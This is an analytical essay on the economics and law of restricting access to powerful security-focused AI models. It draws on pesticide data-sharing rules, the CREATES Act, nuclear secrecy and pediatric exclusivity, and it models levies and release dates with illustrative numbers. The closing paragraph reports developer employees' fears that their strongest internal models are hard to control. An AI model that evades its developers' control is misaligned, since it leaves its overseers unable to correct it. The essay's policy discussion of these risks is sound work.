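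One problem with a duty to share results is legal risk. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reported a lawyer's warning that a bank that submits flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 information-sharing law offers some protection, but it was due to expire again on 30 September. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advised companies to look for contract terms that could replace the law's protections.

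A central store of unrepaired flaws would also be a very attractive target for hackers. Katie Moussouris, a veteran of flaw disclosure, asked why anyone would hack a thousand software makers "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place", according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). She also thinks the CERT centre has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first. IBM, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have started their own coordination projects.

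If the government chooses the users, which the White House denies, it could make sharing results a condition of access. A company that wants access would also find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request from the government for its findings. With a published duty, every company would at least be told the same thing.

### Selling early warnings

Anyone who learns of a software flaw before others do can protect paying customers and leave everyone else exposed. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares a company that sells warnings about flaws with a public body, modelled on CERT, that gives the warnings to everyone for free.

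In the model, an honest researcher and a criminal race to find one flaw. The company pays the researcher a reward, *p*<sub>b</sub>, for reporting it and charges each subscriber a fee, *p*<sub>s</sub>. Users differ in how much an attack would hurt them. A user of type θ loses θ², and θ is spread evenly between zero and a maximum. If *K* is the chance that a subscription prevents an attack, a user subscribes when:

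θ² × *K* > *p*<sub>s</sub>

The company chooses the reward and fee that maximize its profit. Under these assumptions, that fee attracts only the third of users with the most to lose.

The company also has a reason to leak the flaw once its subscribers are safe, because making it public exposes everyone else to attack and so makes a subscription worth more. The table applies the model's formulas to the values behind one of the paper's graphs (a maximum θ of 7, a search-cost parameter of 24, and no chance of finding the flaw without effort). Losses are averages per user in the model's units.

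| | Free public body | Paid service that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the criminal finds the flaw first | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Loss from those attacks | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Loss from leaked flaws | 0 | 0.34 |
| Subscription fees | 0 | 0.51 |
| Total cost to users | 1.19 | 1.96 |

The reward does some good because it makes the researcher try harder and the criminal, who is now less likely to win, try less. But leaks and fees harm users far more than this helps them. With these values nobody reports a flaw to the public body, so users are better off with no warnings than with a company that sells and leaks them. Kannan and Telang find that this holds in almost every case.

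The assumption about leaks is a strong one, and there is no evidence that any Glasswing member has leaked a flaw to frighten customers. Doing so would violate the disclosure norms in Anthropic's terms. If the company can't leak, it does better, but beats the free public body only under certain conditions. It still has a reason to set a fee that many users won't pay.

In the paper, the best arrangement is a public body that pays researchers and then warns everyone about the flaws they find, which always does better than the market. For gated models, this suggests paying approved firms to search shared software for flaws, perhaps with money from a levy, and releasing the fixes for free. CERT would be an obvious candidate to run this scheme if it had enough analysts.

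### How long should the software's maker have?

A duty to share must include a rule for when the public learns of a flaw. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a case in which a public body sets a protected period, when only the vendor knows of the flaw, and the vendor decides when to release a patch.

A fast patch costs the vendor more, because it has to take engineers off other work. Waiting hurts its customers, but the vendor bears only part of that harm, for instance through lost sales. In simplified notation, society wants the patch date *t* that minimises *C*(*t*) + *D*(*t*), where *C* is the cost of the patch and *D* is the harm to customers. The vendor minimises:

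*C*(*t*) + λ × *D*(*t*)

Here λ is the share of the harm that the vendor bears. Whenever it is below 1, the vendor tends to be too slow.

Suppose λ is 20%. Attacks cost customers $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $50,000 a day once it is public. These figures are invented. The table shows amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Patch ready | Cost of the patch | Harm if the flaw stays secret | Vendor's burden if it stays secret | Vendor's burden if the public learns on day 60 |
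|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 900 | 300 | 960 | 960 |
| Day 60 | 500 | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| Day 90 | 400 | 900 | 580 | 820 |

Fixing the flaw on day 60 is best for society, with a total cost of $1.1 million. Left alone, the vendor waits until day 90 because that saves it $40,000. If the vendor knows that the flaw will become public on day 60, waiting costs it an extra $200,000, so it fixes the flaw by then.

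Arora and colleagues conclude that the public body should usually set a shorter period than the vendor would like, and that a longer period doesn't always lead to a better patch. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* studied real vendors and found that disclosure made them nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

This works when someone outside the vendor finds the flaw. When an admitted firm finds a flaw in its own product, nobody else knows when the period should start. The developer's records of how the firm used the model might show when the firm found the flaw, but partners asked for confidentiality partly to keep such details private. A duty to report these flaws would therefore be hard to enforce.

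One extension of the model covers users who can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature. If many can, the public body should disclose sooner, although this can leave the users who can't protect themselves worse off. Security companies sell much the same protection. Their products can block attacks on a flaw that the vendor hasn't repaired yet, but only if somebody tells the companies about the flaw.

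### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Since 2008, Microsoft has told approved security companies about flaws in its products shortly before it releases its monthly patches. Under its Active Protections Program, companies usually get a day's notice, and the most trusted get up to five days. This gives them time to have rules that block attacks ready on the day of the patch. Without the warning, they would start studying the patch at the same time as criminals.

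In March 2012, attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. It matched material Microsoft had sent to members. Two months later, Microsoft expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

In a more damaging case in July 2025, attackers broke into more than 400 organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said Microsoft had notified members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The attacks began on 7 July, a day before the first patch. Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details, but nobody has publicly proved that one did.

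Microsoft then stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Those companies now get a written description when the patch comes out, Bloomberg reported in August 2025. This response to the suspected leak created a new group of excluded firms. A Chinese security company now starts later than its American competitors, largely because of its government and perhaps through no fault of its own.

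A duty to give early warnings about flaws that Mythos finds would face the same problem, because each additional recipient can protect more customers but might also leak the warning. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. Defenders therefore need the warning more than they did in 2008, but a leak also does its damage sooner. It would make sense to send most security companies only what they need to block an attack, and to share the sample code only with the few that can't do that without it.

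### Why search if rivals get the result?

A firm that must share what it finds has less reason to search for flaws. Suppose ten firms build on the same open-source component, and only one has access to a restricted AI model. A thorough search would cost that firm $60,000 and lead to a repair worth $50,000 to each of the ten. If it repairs only its own copy, it also gains $30,000 in profit from having a safer product than its rivals. The firm would therefore gain $20,000 from the search if it kept the repair private, but lose $10,000 if it had to share it.

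| Rule | Searching firm's gain or loss | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|
| It may keep the repair to itself | $50,000 + $30,000 − $60,000 = $20,000 | Yes |
| It must share the repair for free | $50,000 − $60,000 = −$10,000 | No |
| It must share, and the ten split the cost | $50,000 − $6,000 = $44,000 | Yes |

Under free sharing, the ten firms miss repairs worth $500,000 because none of them will spend $60,000 on the search. This happens only when the search costs more than the searching firm's own repair is worth. If the search cost $40,000, the firm would do it under any of the three rules. Models like Mythos have made searching much cheaper, so a duty to share may discourage less searching than it would have a few years ago.

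Organizations other than the admitted firms can also do the searching. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it doesn't compete with most of the companies that use them.

The incentive is worse when a firm tests its own products. If CrowdStrike had to report every flaw it found in its own code, and each report could help a competitor's sales team or a plaintiff's lawyer, its managers might prefer not to look very hard. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a US government agency, wants the law to protect companies that report their own flaws. Without such protection, a duty to share results could make software less safe.

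### Paying for shared results under pesticide law

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in the United States must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safety studies, which can cost millions of dollars. The country would pay many times for the same knowledge if every later maker of the same chemical had to repeat them. But if later makers could use the first company's studies for free, each company would want to wait for another to go first.

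The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act deals with this by requiring payment. For ten years after the EPA registers a new active ingredient, other applicants may not rely on the first company's studies without its permission. After that, they may rely on a study if they offer to pay, until 15 years after the company submitted it, when it becomes free to use.

If the two companies can't agree on a price within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration. A later applicant that won't take part can lose its registration, and a first company that won't loses its right to payment. The EPA can approve the product before the price is set. This is probably the most useful feature for AI, because a head start of a few months could easily end before two competitors agreed on what a harness was worth.

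The law doesn't say how arbitrators should calculate the price, and companies have argued over whether it should cover only a share of the cost of the studies or also the profit from selling sooner. For gated models, splitting the cost is better. Much of the extra profit from being early exists only because other firms are excluded, so including it in the price would make those firms pay for gains that came from their own exclusion.

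Sharing pesticide studies differs from sharing work on software flaws in two ways. First, a later pesticide maker can rely on earlier studies without seeing them, because the EPA has them. A firm has to see a harness to use it, and can then copy the idea and refuse to pay, so it should commit to arbitration before seeing it. Second, a safety study nearly always produces a result that others can use, but a search for flaws may find nothing. The payment should therefore also cover a share of the unsuccessful searches, or firms will search only where they expect to find something.

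A duty to share results would be much safer legally if it were announced before a firm accepts access than if it covered what the firm has already found. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's studies could be its property. Monsanto couldn't object to the use of studies it submitted after Congress announced the payment rules. But it might have a claim to compensation from the government for studies it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised to keep them confidential. Glasswing's members also got promises of confidentiality, but from Anthropic rather than the government.

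### When the method is the danger

Some results are too dangerous to share in full, even after a delay. For example, an approved firm might use a restricted model to find a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

A program's maker can repair an ordinary flaw in it, but a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption algorithm affects every product that uses the algorithm. The only full repair is to replace the algorithm everywhere, which can take years. Even then, someone who has stored old encrypted messages may still be able to read them. A duty to share results that covered methods without exception would require the firm to publish its method, and criminals could use it long before most companies had replaced the algorithm.

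Excluded firms can protect themselves without learning the method, as long as they know what to switch to. The United States already has newer encryption standards designed to resist attack by quantum computers. If the weakness doesn't affect those standards, the firm could tell everyone to adopt them without naming the algorithm it had broken. A duty to share could require the firm to announce the remedy to everyone on the same day while disclosing the method to almost nobody.

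Knowing which algorithm is weak would still be an advantage, because a company could replace that one first. A trader could also make a lot of money by betting against companies that depend on the algorithm. The firm should therefore share the details only with people who can't profit from them, such as government cryptographers.

Outsiders also need some reason to believe a result they can't inspect. An independent body, such as a national cybersecurity agency, could examine the weakness in private and confirm that it is real. It could also check other secret results, including the Glasswing findings that Schneier had to take on trust. But somebody else with an equally good model might well find the same weakness before most companies had switched.

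## What happened when drugs and nuclear technology were restricted for safety?

American law has dealt before with safety rules that also kept out competitors. In 2019 Congress gave makers of generic drugs a right to buy samples of dangerous medicines. Disputes over samples have since become rare, and the safety rules remain in force. In the 1950s the government opened its nuclear secrets to companies that passed a security check, but the firms that had started early still won most of the market. A third policy instead protected drug companies from competition for six extra months if they tested their medicines in children. Nobody appears to have proposed copying these remedies for gated AI models.

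### How Celgene kept its samples

Thalidomide, a sedative sold from the 1950s, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. It later proved effective against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The drug company Celgene sold it for that purpose and in 2005 launched a derivative, lenalidomide, under the name Revlimid. Because Revlimid could also harm a foetus, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required a strict programme to control who prescribed and distributed it.

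The FDA calls such a programme a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy. In March 2019 it had 74 of them in force, and under 35 of these, companies could supply only specially certified pharmacies, hospitals or clinics, according to *Generic Drug Development* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. This gave the makers of those drugs some power over their rivals. A generic maker needs samples of the original drug to test its copy against. It normally buys them from a wholesaler, but when wholesalers can't sell the drug freely, it has to ask the original's maker, which is its competitor.

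Celgene noticed this early. The news organisation ProPublica found an internal presentation which noted that the programme could make it "more difficult for generic companies to access" thalidomide for testing. By 2012 at least six generic makers had asked to buy Revlimid, and Celgene had refused them all. It cited the danger of birth defects, but it routinely supplied researchers and universities. (A spokesman later told KQED that Celgene had sold samples to generic makers and would continue to.)

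The regulators achieved very little. In August 2012 the FDA directed Celgene to sell a small amount to one generic maker, but couldn't enforce the directive. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted to sue, but the commissioners lost interest after Celgene promised to supply any company whose safety plan the FDA had approved. The FDA approved a plan from the generic maker Mylan in July 2013, and Celgene still refused to sell. The FTC closed its case in 2017 without acting. Jon Leibowitz, its chairman at the time of the promise, told ProPublica that the commission would "certainly" have sued if it had known how long the delays would last.

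Mylan brought its own antitrust case in 2014. Celgene settled it five years later for $62 million, days after agreeing to pay $55 million in a related class action, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Celgene resolves cancer drug antitrust case with Mylan* (2019). Revlimid's sales were $5 billion in 2014, so the two payments together equaled less than nine days of that year's revenue from the drug.

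Celgene's many patents, including some on the safety programme itself, were another obstacle besides samples, according to WHYY's *How a drugmaker gamed the system to keep generic competition away*. In 2015 Celgene settled a patent case by letting one generic maker enter in March 2022, with less than 10% of the market in the first year. Similar deals with other companies put off unlimited competition until 2026. The health insurer Centene is now suing over the patents and settlements, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that real generic competition would otherwise have begun by 2021. A right to samples would therefore not have been enough to open this market quickly.

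The capped entry of generics did little to lower prices. A month's supply for the ProPublica reporter, who takes the drug himself, cost $19,660 as Revlimid and $17,349 as a generic, or 12% less. Generics usually cut a drug's price by about 85% within a year. Similarly, if an AI developer admits CrowdStrike's rivals but tightly limits how much they can use its model, those rivals may not be able to serve enough clients to force CrowdStrike's prices down.

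Drug companies also withheld samples when no safety rule restricted distribution. GAO reports that by February 2019 generic makers had complained to the FDA about access to 54 drugs, 29 of which had no safety-based limits on distribution. The manufacturers of those 29 had restricted supply by choice.

### A right to buy, with a safety check

Starting in 2014, the FDA first offered to review a generic maker's test plans and send the brand-name company a letter saying that supplying samples wouldn't break the safety rules. Officials at three of the five brand-name companies GAO interviewed said these letters answered their safety concerns. But three of the four generic makers said the letters weren't useful because they didn't require anyone to sell.

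The CREATES Act of December 2019 added the obligation. In a presentation, Sharon Coleman, an FDA lawyer, sets out the four steps of the process for a drug with a restrictive safety programme (Coleman, in *Overview*).

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the planned tests are safe enough | FDA | 120 days |
| Offer to sell samples | Brand-name company | 20 days after it has both the request and the FDA's authorisation |
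| Respond to the offer | Generic maker | 10 days |
| Deliver the samples | Brand-name company | 31 days after it has both documents |

A generic maker that plans to test on people must show that they will have protections comparable to those in the original drug's safety programme. The brand-name company may not charge more than the wholesale list price or add its own conditions. The Act also removes the legal excuse for refusing, because supplying authorised samples doesn't violate the safety programme, as the law firm Covington (2020) explains.

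A generic maker that doesn't get its samples can sue the drug's seller. The court can order the sale before it decides about money, and if the seller loses, it pays the generic maker's legal costs. If the seller had no legitimate business reason for the delay, it may also have to pay a penalty of up to all the revenue the drug earned during the delay. Revlimid earned $12.8 billion in the year before the first generics arrived, according to Citeline's *End Of An Era*. At that rate, the maximum penalty for a one-month delay would be more than $1 billion, compared with the $62 million that Celgene paid Mylan for years of delay.

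### Did the law work?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *H.R. 965, the CREATES Act of 2019* (2019) forecast that earlier generics would reduce the federal deficit by $3.9 billion between 2019 and 2029, $3.3 billion of it from lower spending and the rest from higher revenue. The forecast was for a House committee's version of the bill, not the final law, and nobody appears to have checked it against what happened. An estimate quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* put the cost of restricted distribution at $5.4 billion a year, with the federal government paying a third. The federal share is $1.8 billion a year, but CBO's forecast never exceeds $637 million in any year. So even if both figures are right, the law would recover only about a third of the government's loss.

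Companies have rarely used the right to sue. Only two cases had been brought under the Act by December 2024, and neither got beyond the opening documents, according to John Cox, a lawyer who thinks the law is unfair to brand-name companies (Cox (2024), *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics*). In the first, Teva sued Amicus in July 2021 over samples of a drug for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. Teva dropped the case when Amicus agreed to supply the samples, according to Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva’s Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act*. In the second, the brand-name company Eisai sued to establish that it could refuse to supply its Alzheimer's drug to a firm called NewLife. Eisai suspected that NewLife wanted to pass the drug to others, some of them abroad, as Swan describes. It withdrew the case after the two companies talked.

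The lack of lawsuits is probably a sign of success. The generic drug industry says that refusals have almost or entirely disappeared, and it has little reason to exaggerate, since a continuing problem would help it lobby for more. Generic makers have also used the safety check. Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* counted 60 authorisations and two denials. However, the law may not be the only cause, because GAO found that complaints to the FDA were generally falling before the law passed. Cox also points out that nobody publishes how many requests companies make or how long the samples take to arrive.

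Before the Act, *Don’t sell out safety* argued that weakening the restrictions would create "unjustified risks to patient safety." The controls on these drugs have largely remained in place. Brand-name and generic lenalidomide now share one safety programme, and the FDA has approved an updated version that the companies submitted in October 2025. Pomalidomide, a related drug, has separate programmes for the brand and the generic, but they are very similar, according to *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs*.

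It's harder to tell whether patients are as safe as before. The FDA requires the lenalidomide programme to report every known pregnancy and its outcome, but no count from the years since generics arrived seems to be public. There isn't a good baseline either. KQED reports that a government inspector concluded in 2013 that the FDA couldn't prove its safety programmes had improved safety.

### What would carry over to AI

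The most useful idea in the CREATES Act is to take the safety decision away from the seller. Under a similar rule for AI, an independent body would decide whether Sophos could handle Mythos safely. If it could, Anthropic would have to sell to Sophos within a month, on the terms it gave CrowdStrike. The FDA's earlier letters suggest that certifying a buyer as safe would achieve little unless the seller also had to sell to it.

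The drug timetable is much too slow for AI access, though. The safety review and delivery can take 151 days (about 22 weeks), whereas the head start in ordinary software work lasted nine weeks. Revlimid had the American market to itself for 16 years, so a five-month wait mattered little compared with what a rival stood to gain. A body reviewing access to AI models would need to decide in days or weeks, as Anthropic now aims to do for two of its three tiers.

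Celgene and Anthropic also have different motives for refusing access. Celgene refused companies that wanted to take its own customers. Sophos competes mainly with Anthropic's customer, and Anthropic loses a sale by turning Sophos away. Heavy penalties for refusing are meant to deter companies from shutting out their own competitors, a motive Anthropic has only to the extent that it sells security products itself. A developer may keep its list of approved users short because it is cautious or lacks computing power, and a large fine could push it into admitting firms it has good reason to doubt.

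A generic maker also needs only a limited quantity of a drug, for tests whose plans the FDA can review in advance. A security firm would use the model every day, on code that no reviewer has seen. Under the CREATES Act, the FDA checks a plan once, but a similar rule for AI would have to let the developer monitor use and cut off a firm that broke the conditions. It should also let the developer confirm who is requesting access. Cox complains that the drug law gives companies no way to do this, and Eisai's suspicions about NewLife show why a developer would want one.

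### Opening up nuclear secrets

Nuclear power is a closer match to AI in the parties involved. After the Second World War, the US government kept most knowledge of reactors secret and paid a few companies to work with it. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and Westinghouse developed reactors for submarines. When the government decided to let private companies build nuclear power stations, these contractors already had information about reactors that their competitors weren't allowed to read.

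President Eisenhower told Congress in February 1954 that he wanted to prevent the few contractors with access to nuclear technology from building a patent monopoly that would shut out later entrants. He hoped that special rules would be needed for only five years. The Atomic Energy Act, which he signed that August, let the Atomic Energy Commission license private reactors and gave it several ways to share the contractors' advantage with other companies.

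One was the access permit. A company that could use secret information in its civilian business could apply for a permit and read the relevant reports once its staff had passed security checks. More sensitive material required a more thorough check, rather like the tiers of today's AI programmes. The Commission issued hundreds of permits within a few years. In the mid-1950s it also declassified a lot of reactor science, which companies could then read without a permit.

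The Commission widened access but stayed much stricter about enriching uranium, which can produce fuel for bombs as well as for power stations. Some companies privately researched gas centrifuges, a compact way of enriching uranium, until the Commission stopped this work in 1967 for fear that it would help other countries build weapons. An AI developer could likewise give many firms access to a model's ordinary security functions but allow very few to use its ability to attack power grids.

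The Act also allowed compulsory licensing of patents. If an invention was of primary importance to atomic energy, the Commission could make its owner license it to competitors for a reasonable royalty. This power initially covered patent applications filed in the first five years, but Congress kept extending it, eventually to those filed before September 1979. The Commission apparently never ordered a licence. Perhaps the threat was enough, as it seems to have been with drug samples. Patents also may not have been much of a barrier, because the government owned many of the important ones and licensed them for free.

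Antitrust review of reactor licences eventually had more effect. The Act required the Commission to seek the Justice Department's advice on competition before it licensed a commercial reactor, but for years the Commission avoided this by licensing power stations as research projects. Congress closed this loophole in 1970, and reviews became a routine part of applications for new plants. They mostly concerned competition between electricity companies, not between reactor makers. Many led to licence conditions requiring a large utility to carry power for small ones over its lines or sell them a share of the plant. Alabama Power, for example, had to offer a local cooperative part ownership of its Farley plant, and a federal appeals court upheld that condition in 1982.

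Those conditions did not change reactor safety rules. A cooperative could own part of a reactor and receive its electricity without running it. Letting a small company use a gated model through a shared provider is attractive for the same reason. In 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, decided that it did not have to repeat the antitrust reviews each time an operating plant changed hands. Congress abolished the reviews for new applications in 2005. By then, other regulators could order utilities to share their power lines and could review mergers.

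None of this removed the early contractors' lead. Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering went on to sell nearly all of America's large power reactors. All four had worked on reactors for the navy, but they also already made boilers or turbines for ordinary power stations, so they might well have won without the secrets. Still, a company learns more from building a reactor than from reading a report about one, and an excluded security firm would also lack practical experience when it finally gets the model.

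The nuclear comparison fails mainly because of differences in ownership and time. Taxpayers had paid for the nuclear secrets and the government controlled them, so it could open them to other firms without taking anything from a private developer, whereas Anthropic built Mythos itself. A reactor also takes years to plan and build, which leaves time for an antitrust review. A similar review of each firm that joined Glasswing could have outlasted the model. Access to AI is easier to withdraw, however, because a developer can cut off a model that it hosts, while the Commission couldn't make an engineer forget a secret report.

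### Buying safety with extra exclusivity

Drug companies used to test few of their medicines in children, so doctors had to guess at doses. In 1997 Congress deliberately created a windfall for companies that run such tests. If a company carries out the studies that the FDA requests in writing, it gets six more months of protection from generic competition, on top of its existing patents and other exclusive rights. It gets the extension even if the drug turns out not to work in children, since doctors need to know that too.

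The offer led to many studies. In a 2018 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine, Michael Sinha and colleagues examined 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. The drugs' makers ran 141 trials with about 20,000 children. The median cost of trials per drug was $36 million, and the median net return to the company was $176 million.

Rewarding companies with six more months of exclusivity for studying their drugs in children is expensive, and the size of the reward depends on how well a drug sells, which has little to do with the value of the studies. Jennifer Li and colleagues, in a 2007 paper in JAMA, looked at nine drugs and found that the results ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a profit of $507.9 million. If exclusivity brings a company $1 billion a year, six more months are worth $500 million. If it brings $10 million a year, they are worth $5 million, and the company will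 probably turn down a $20 million trial however much children need it. A drug whose exclusive rights have already expired earns nothing extra. In 2003 Congress added a law that lets the FDA require studies in children for many new drugs.

Patients and insurers pay for the reward through higher prices. In 2001 the FDA estimated the cost at roughly $14 billion over 20 years.

An AI version might let admitted firms keep their exclusive access for longer if they repaired flaws in shared software. In the earlier ten-firm market, six more months of exclusion would be worth $36 million to each of the two admitted firms. If the repairs cost $10 million in total, the two would receive $72 million for $10 million of work, all of it from the other eight firms. The delay would also cost society the $16 million a month that those eight could otherwise save, so paying for the repairs directly would be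 far cheaper.

The two kinds of exclusivity also have different purposes. A drug patent rewards invention, and six extra months add little to protection that has usually lasted for years. A gated release is meant to last only as long as the danger does, and six extra months could double its length or more. If the model had become safe to release, the developer would be withholding it from competitors only to reward the admitted firms. The written request is still worth copying. The FDA tells a company exactly which studies it wants and grants the reward only after receiving them, whereas Anthropic gave Glasswing's members access and credits for defensive work in general.

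## Would these remedies make developers less willing to restrict access?

These remedies probably wouldn't make the developers that have restricted models so far much less willing to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have earned little from keeping their customers' rivals out, so losing those earnings wouldn't give them much reason to stop. But if a developer restricted a model mainly for the fees, a badly designed levy could lead it to release the model to everybody or keep it for itself. An early release date is riskier because it affects developers whatever their reasons for restricting access.

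### The developer's choice

A developer that cares only about its own profit will gate a model when:

*F* − *V* > *S* − *H*

*F* is the fees that admitted firms pay for admission, on top of the ordinary price of using the model. *V* is the cost of vetting and monitoring those firms. *S* is the profit on the sales the developer gives up by not releasing the model generally. *H* is the harm the developer itself would suffer from general release, for example through lawsuits, lost customers or trouble with the government. Harm to strangers counts only if it also harms the developer, though a developer that cares about strangers will put *H* higher.

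In the earlier ten-firm market, excluding the other eight firms is worth $36 million to each of the two admitted firms, and each pays $12 million of that to the developer, so *F* is $24 million. Suppose that *V* is $4 million, *S* is $40 million and *H* is $25 million. These numbers are invented. Gating yields 24 − 4 = $20 million and general release yields 40 − 25 = $15 million, so the developer gates the model.

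### Two levies with opposite results

The effect of a levy on this choice depends on whether admitted firms can deduct the developer's fee. Suppose the developer can bargain for a third of what exclusion is worth to a firm. In the standard economic model of bargaining, the fee *f*, in millions of dollars, is then the one that maximises:

*f*<sup>1/3</sup> × (what the firm keeps)<sup>2/3</sup>

Without a levy the firm keeps 36 − *f*, and the best fee is 12.

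Under a 50% levy with fees deductible, the firm pays tax only on what it has left after the fee, so it keeps half of 36 − *f*. Halving that amount at every possible fee doesn't change which fee is best, so the fee stays at $12 million and gating still yields $20 million.

If the levy instead falls on the gross gain, each firm owes $18 million no matter how much it pays the developer. That leaves $18 million per firm to divide, of which the developer gets a third, or $6 million. Total fees fall to $12 million, gating yields only $8 million, and the developer releases the model. The government then collects nothing, because nobody is excluded any more.

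An admitted firm would have no reason to prefer one levy to the other, because it keeps $12 million either way (half of $24 million in the first case, and $18 million minus $6 million in the second). The developer, which decides whether to restrict access, bears all of the extra tax under the gross levy.

If fees are deductible, though, companies could inflate them to reduce the levy. CrowdStrike and the developer could agree on a fee of $30 million, with the developer returning $15 million as free use of other models. If the tax office ignored the free use, the levy would fall from $12 million to $3 million. CrowdStrike would end up with $18 million instead of $12 million, and the developer with $15 million instead of $12 million. Gating would then be more profitable than it was without a levy. To prevent this, the tax office would have to subtract credits and discounts from the fee.

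### Sharing duties and release dates

A duty to share results can have the same effect as the gross levy. If sharing halves the competitive advantage, exclusion is worth $18 million to each admitted firm and the fee falls to $6 million. Gating then yields $8 million, the same as under the levy.

A fixed release date also shortens the period for which firms will pay, but the developer gets some of its lost sales back. Suppose the model must become generally available after three months instead of six, and that sales and harm are spread evenly over the six months. Fees are $12 million, vetting still costs $4 million, and the last three months bring $20 million in sales and $12.5 million in harm:

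12 − 4 + 20 − 12.5 = 15.5

That is only half a million dollars better than immediate release.

| Rule (amounts in $ million) | Fees | Gating yields | Immediate release yields | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 24 | 20 | 15 | Gate |
| 50% levy, fees deductible | 24 | 20 | 15 | Gate |
| 50% levy on the gross gain | 12 | 8 | 15 | Release |
| Sharing that halves the advantage | 12 | 8 | 15 | Release |
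| General release after three months | 12 | 15.5 | 15 | Gate, barely |

### How far the results depend on the numbers

With these figures, the developer would keep restricting access under a gross levy of less than about 21%. It would also do so under a sharing duty that removes up to about 21% of the advantage, or a release date as early as about 80 days after launch.

The date of general release is the most sensitive to assumptions. If software companies repair flaws quickly, most of the harm from general release would come in the first few months. Suppose 80% of it came in the first three. A developer that gated for three months would then bear only $5 million of harm and end up with $23 million, more than it gets from gating for six, so it would choose that date on its own. But if nobody repairs anything and criminals do the same total damage whenever they get the model, gating for three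 months yields only $3 million, and the developer might as well release at once.

The effect also depends on *H*. Without a remedy, the developer restricts access whenever *H* is above $20 million. Under the gross levy, it does so only when *H* is above $32 million. The levy therefore changes the decision only for models with *H* between those two figures, and a developer that expects a release to ruin it will restrict access whatever happens to its fees. This is reassuring only if *H* is high when the danger to the public is high, and it may not be, because a model could do enormous damage to hospitals while its developer pays for almost none of it.

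Developers have a much stronger incentive to keep a model restricted if they can sell the public a version with safeguards. Suppose the safeguarded version brings in $30 million of the $40 million in lost sales and causes only $5 million of the $25 million in harm. Releasing the unrestricted model as well would add $10 million in sales and $20 million in harm, a net loss of $10 million, so the developer would prefer to keep it restricted even under the gross levy. Anthropic has been in roughly this position since it released Fable 5 in June. Good safeguards do cost money. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI spent 700,000 hours of processor time attacking its own system before the GPT-5.6 preview. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $2 million, which is small compared with the sales at stake.

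### Admitting the whole market

Wider admission removes the fees completely, since no firm will pay for exclusion when nobody is excluded, but it also gives the developer new customers. It may therefore be less likely to end gating than the loss of fees alone would suggest.

Suppose that the eight excluded firms account for all $40 million of the lost sales, and that vetting costs $2 million per firm. Admitting all ten firms earns the developer 40 − 20 = $20 million, the same as limiting access to two. It also avoids all of the harm except a small extra risk of a leak. A developer facing the gross levy would then admit all ten firms instead of releasing the model, because it owes no levy if it excludes no one.

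This depends on which customers make up the lost sales. If the eight firms account for only half of those sales, admitting them brings in $20 million, but the cost of vetting uses that up, and general release looks better again. For Mythos, the first case is probably closer, because most customers outside computer security can do their work with the safeguarded version.

### Keeping the model in-house

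A developer can also keep the model in-house. It can still use the model for its own research and products, and it saves the computing power that customers would have used, but it loses the ordinary usage fees from the two admitted firms. Suppose keeping the model in-house is worth $10 million on balance.

| Amounts in $ million | Gate | Release | Keep in-house | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
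| *H* is 25, no levy | 20 | 15 | 10 | Gate |
| *H* is 25, 50% levy on the gross gain | 8 | 15 | 10 | Release |
| *H* is 35, no levy | 20 | 5 | 10 | Gate |
| *H* is 35, 50% levy on the gross gain | 8 | 5 | 10 | Keep in-house |

A remedy that makes restricting access less profitable therefore won't necessarily lead a developer to release a dangerous model to everyone. If the developer fears the harm enough, it will respond to a levy by withdrawing the model from the defenders who had access. CrowdStrike and Sophos would be equal again, but neither could use the model to fix security flaws.

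Developers are already debating this option for reasons that have little to do with fees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with discussions at the two companies, reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Their main worry is that the models are hard to control, and vetting customers does much less to address that than to prevent criminals from misusing a model that works as intended.

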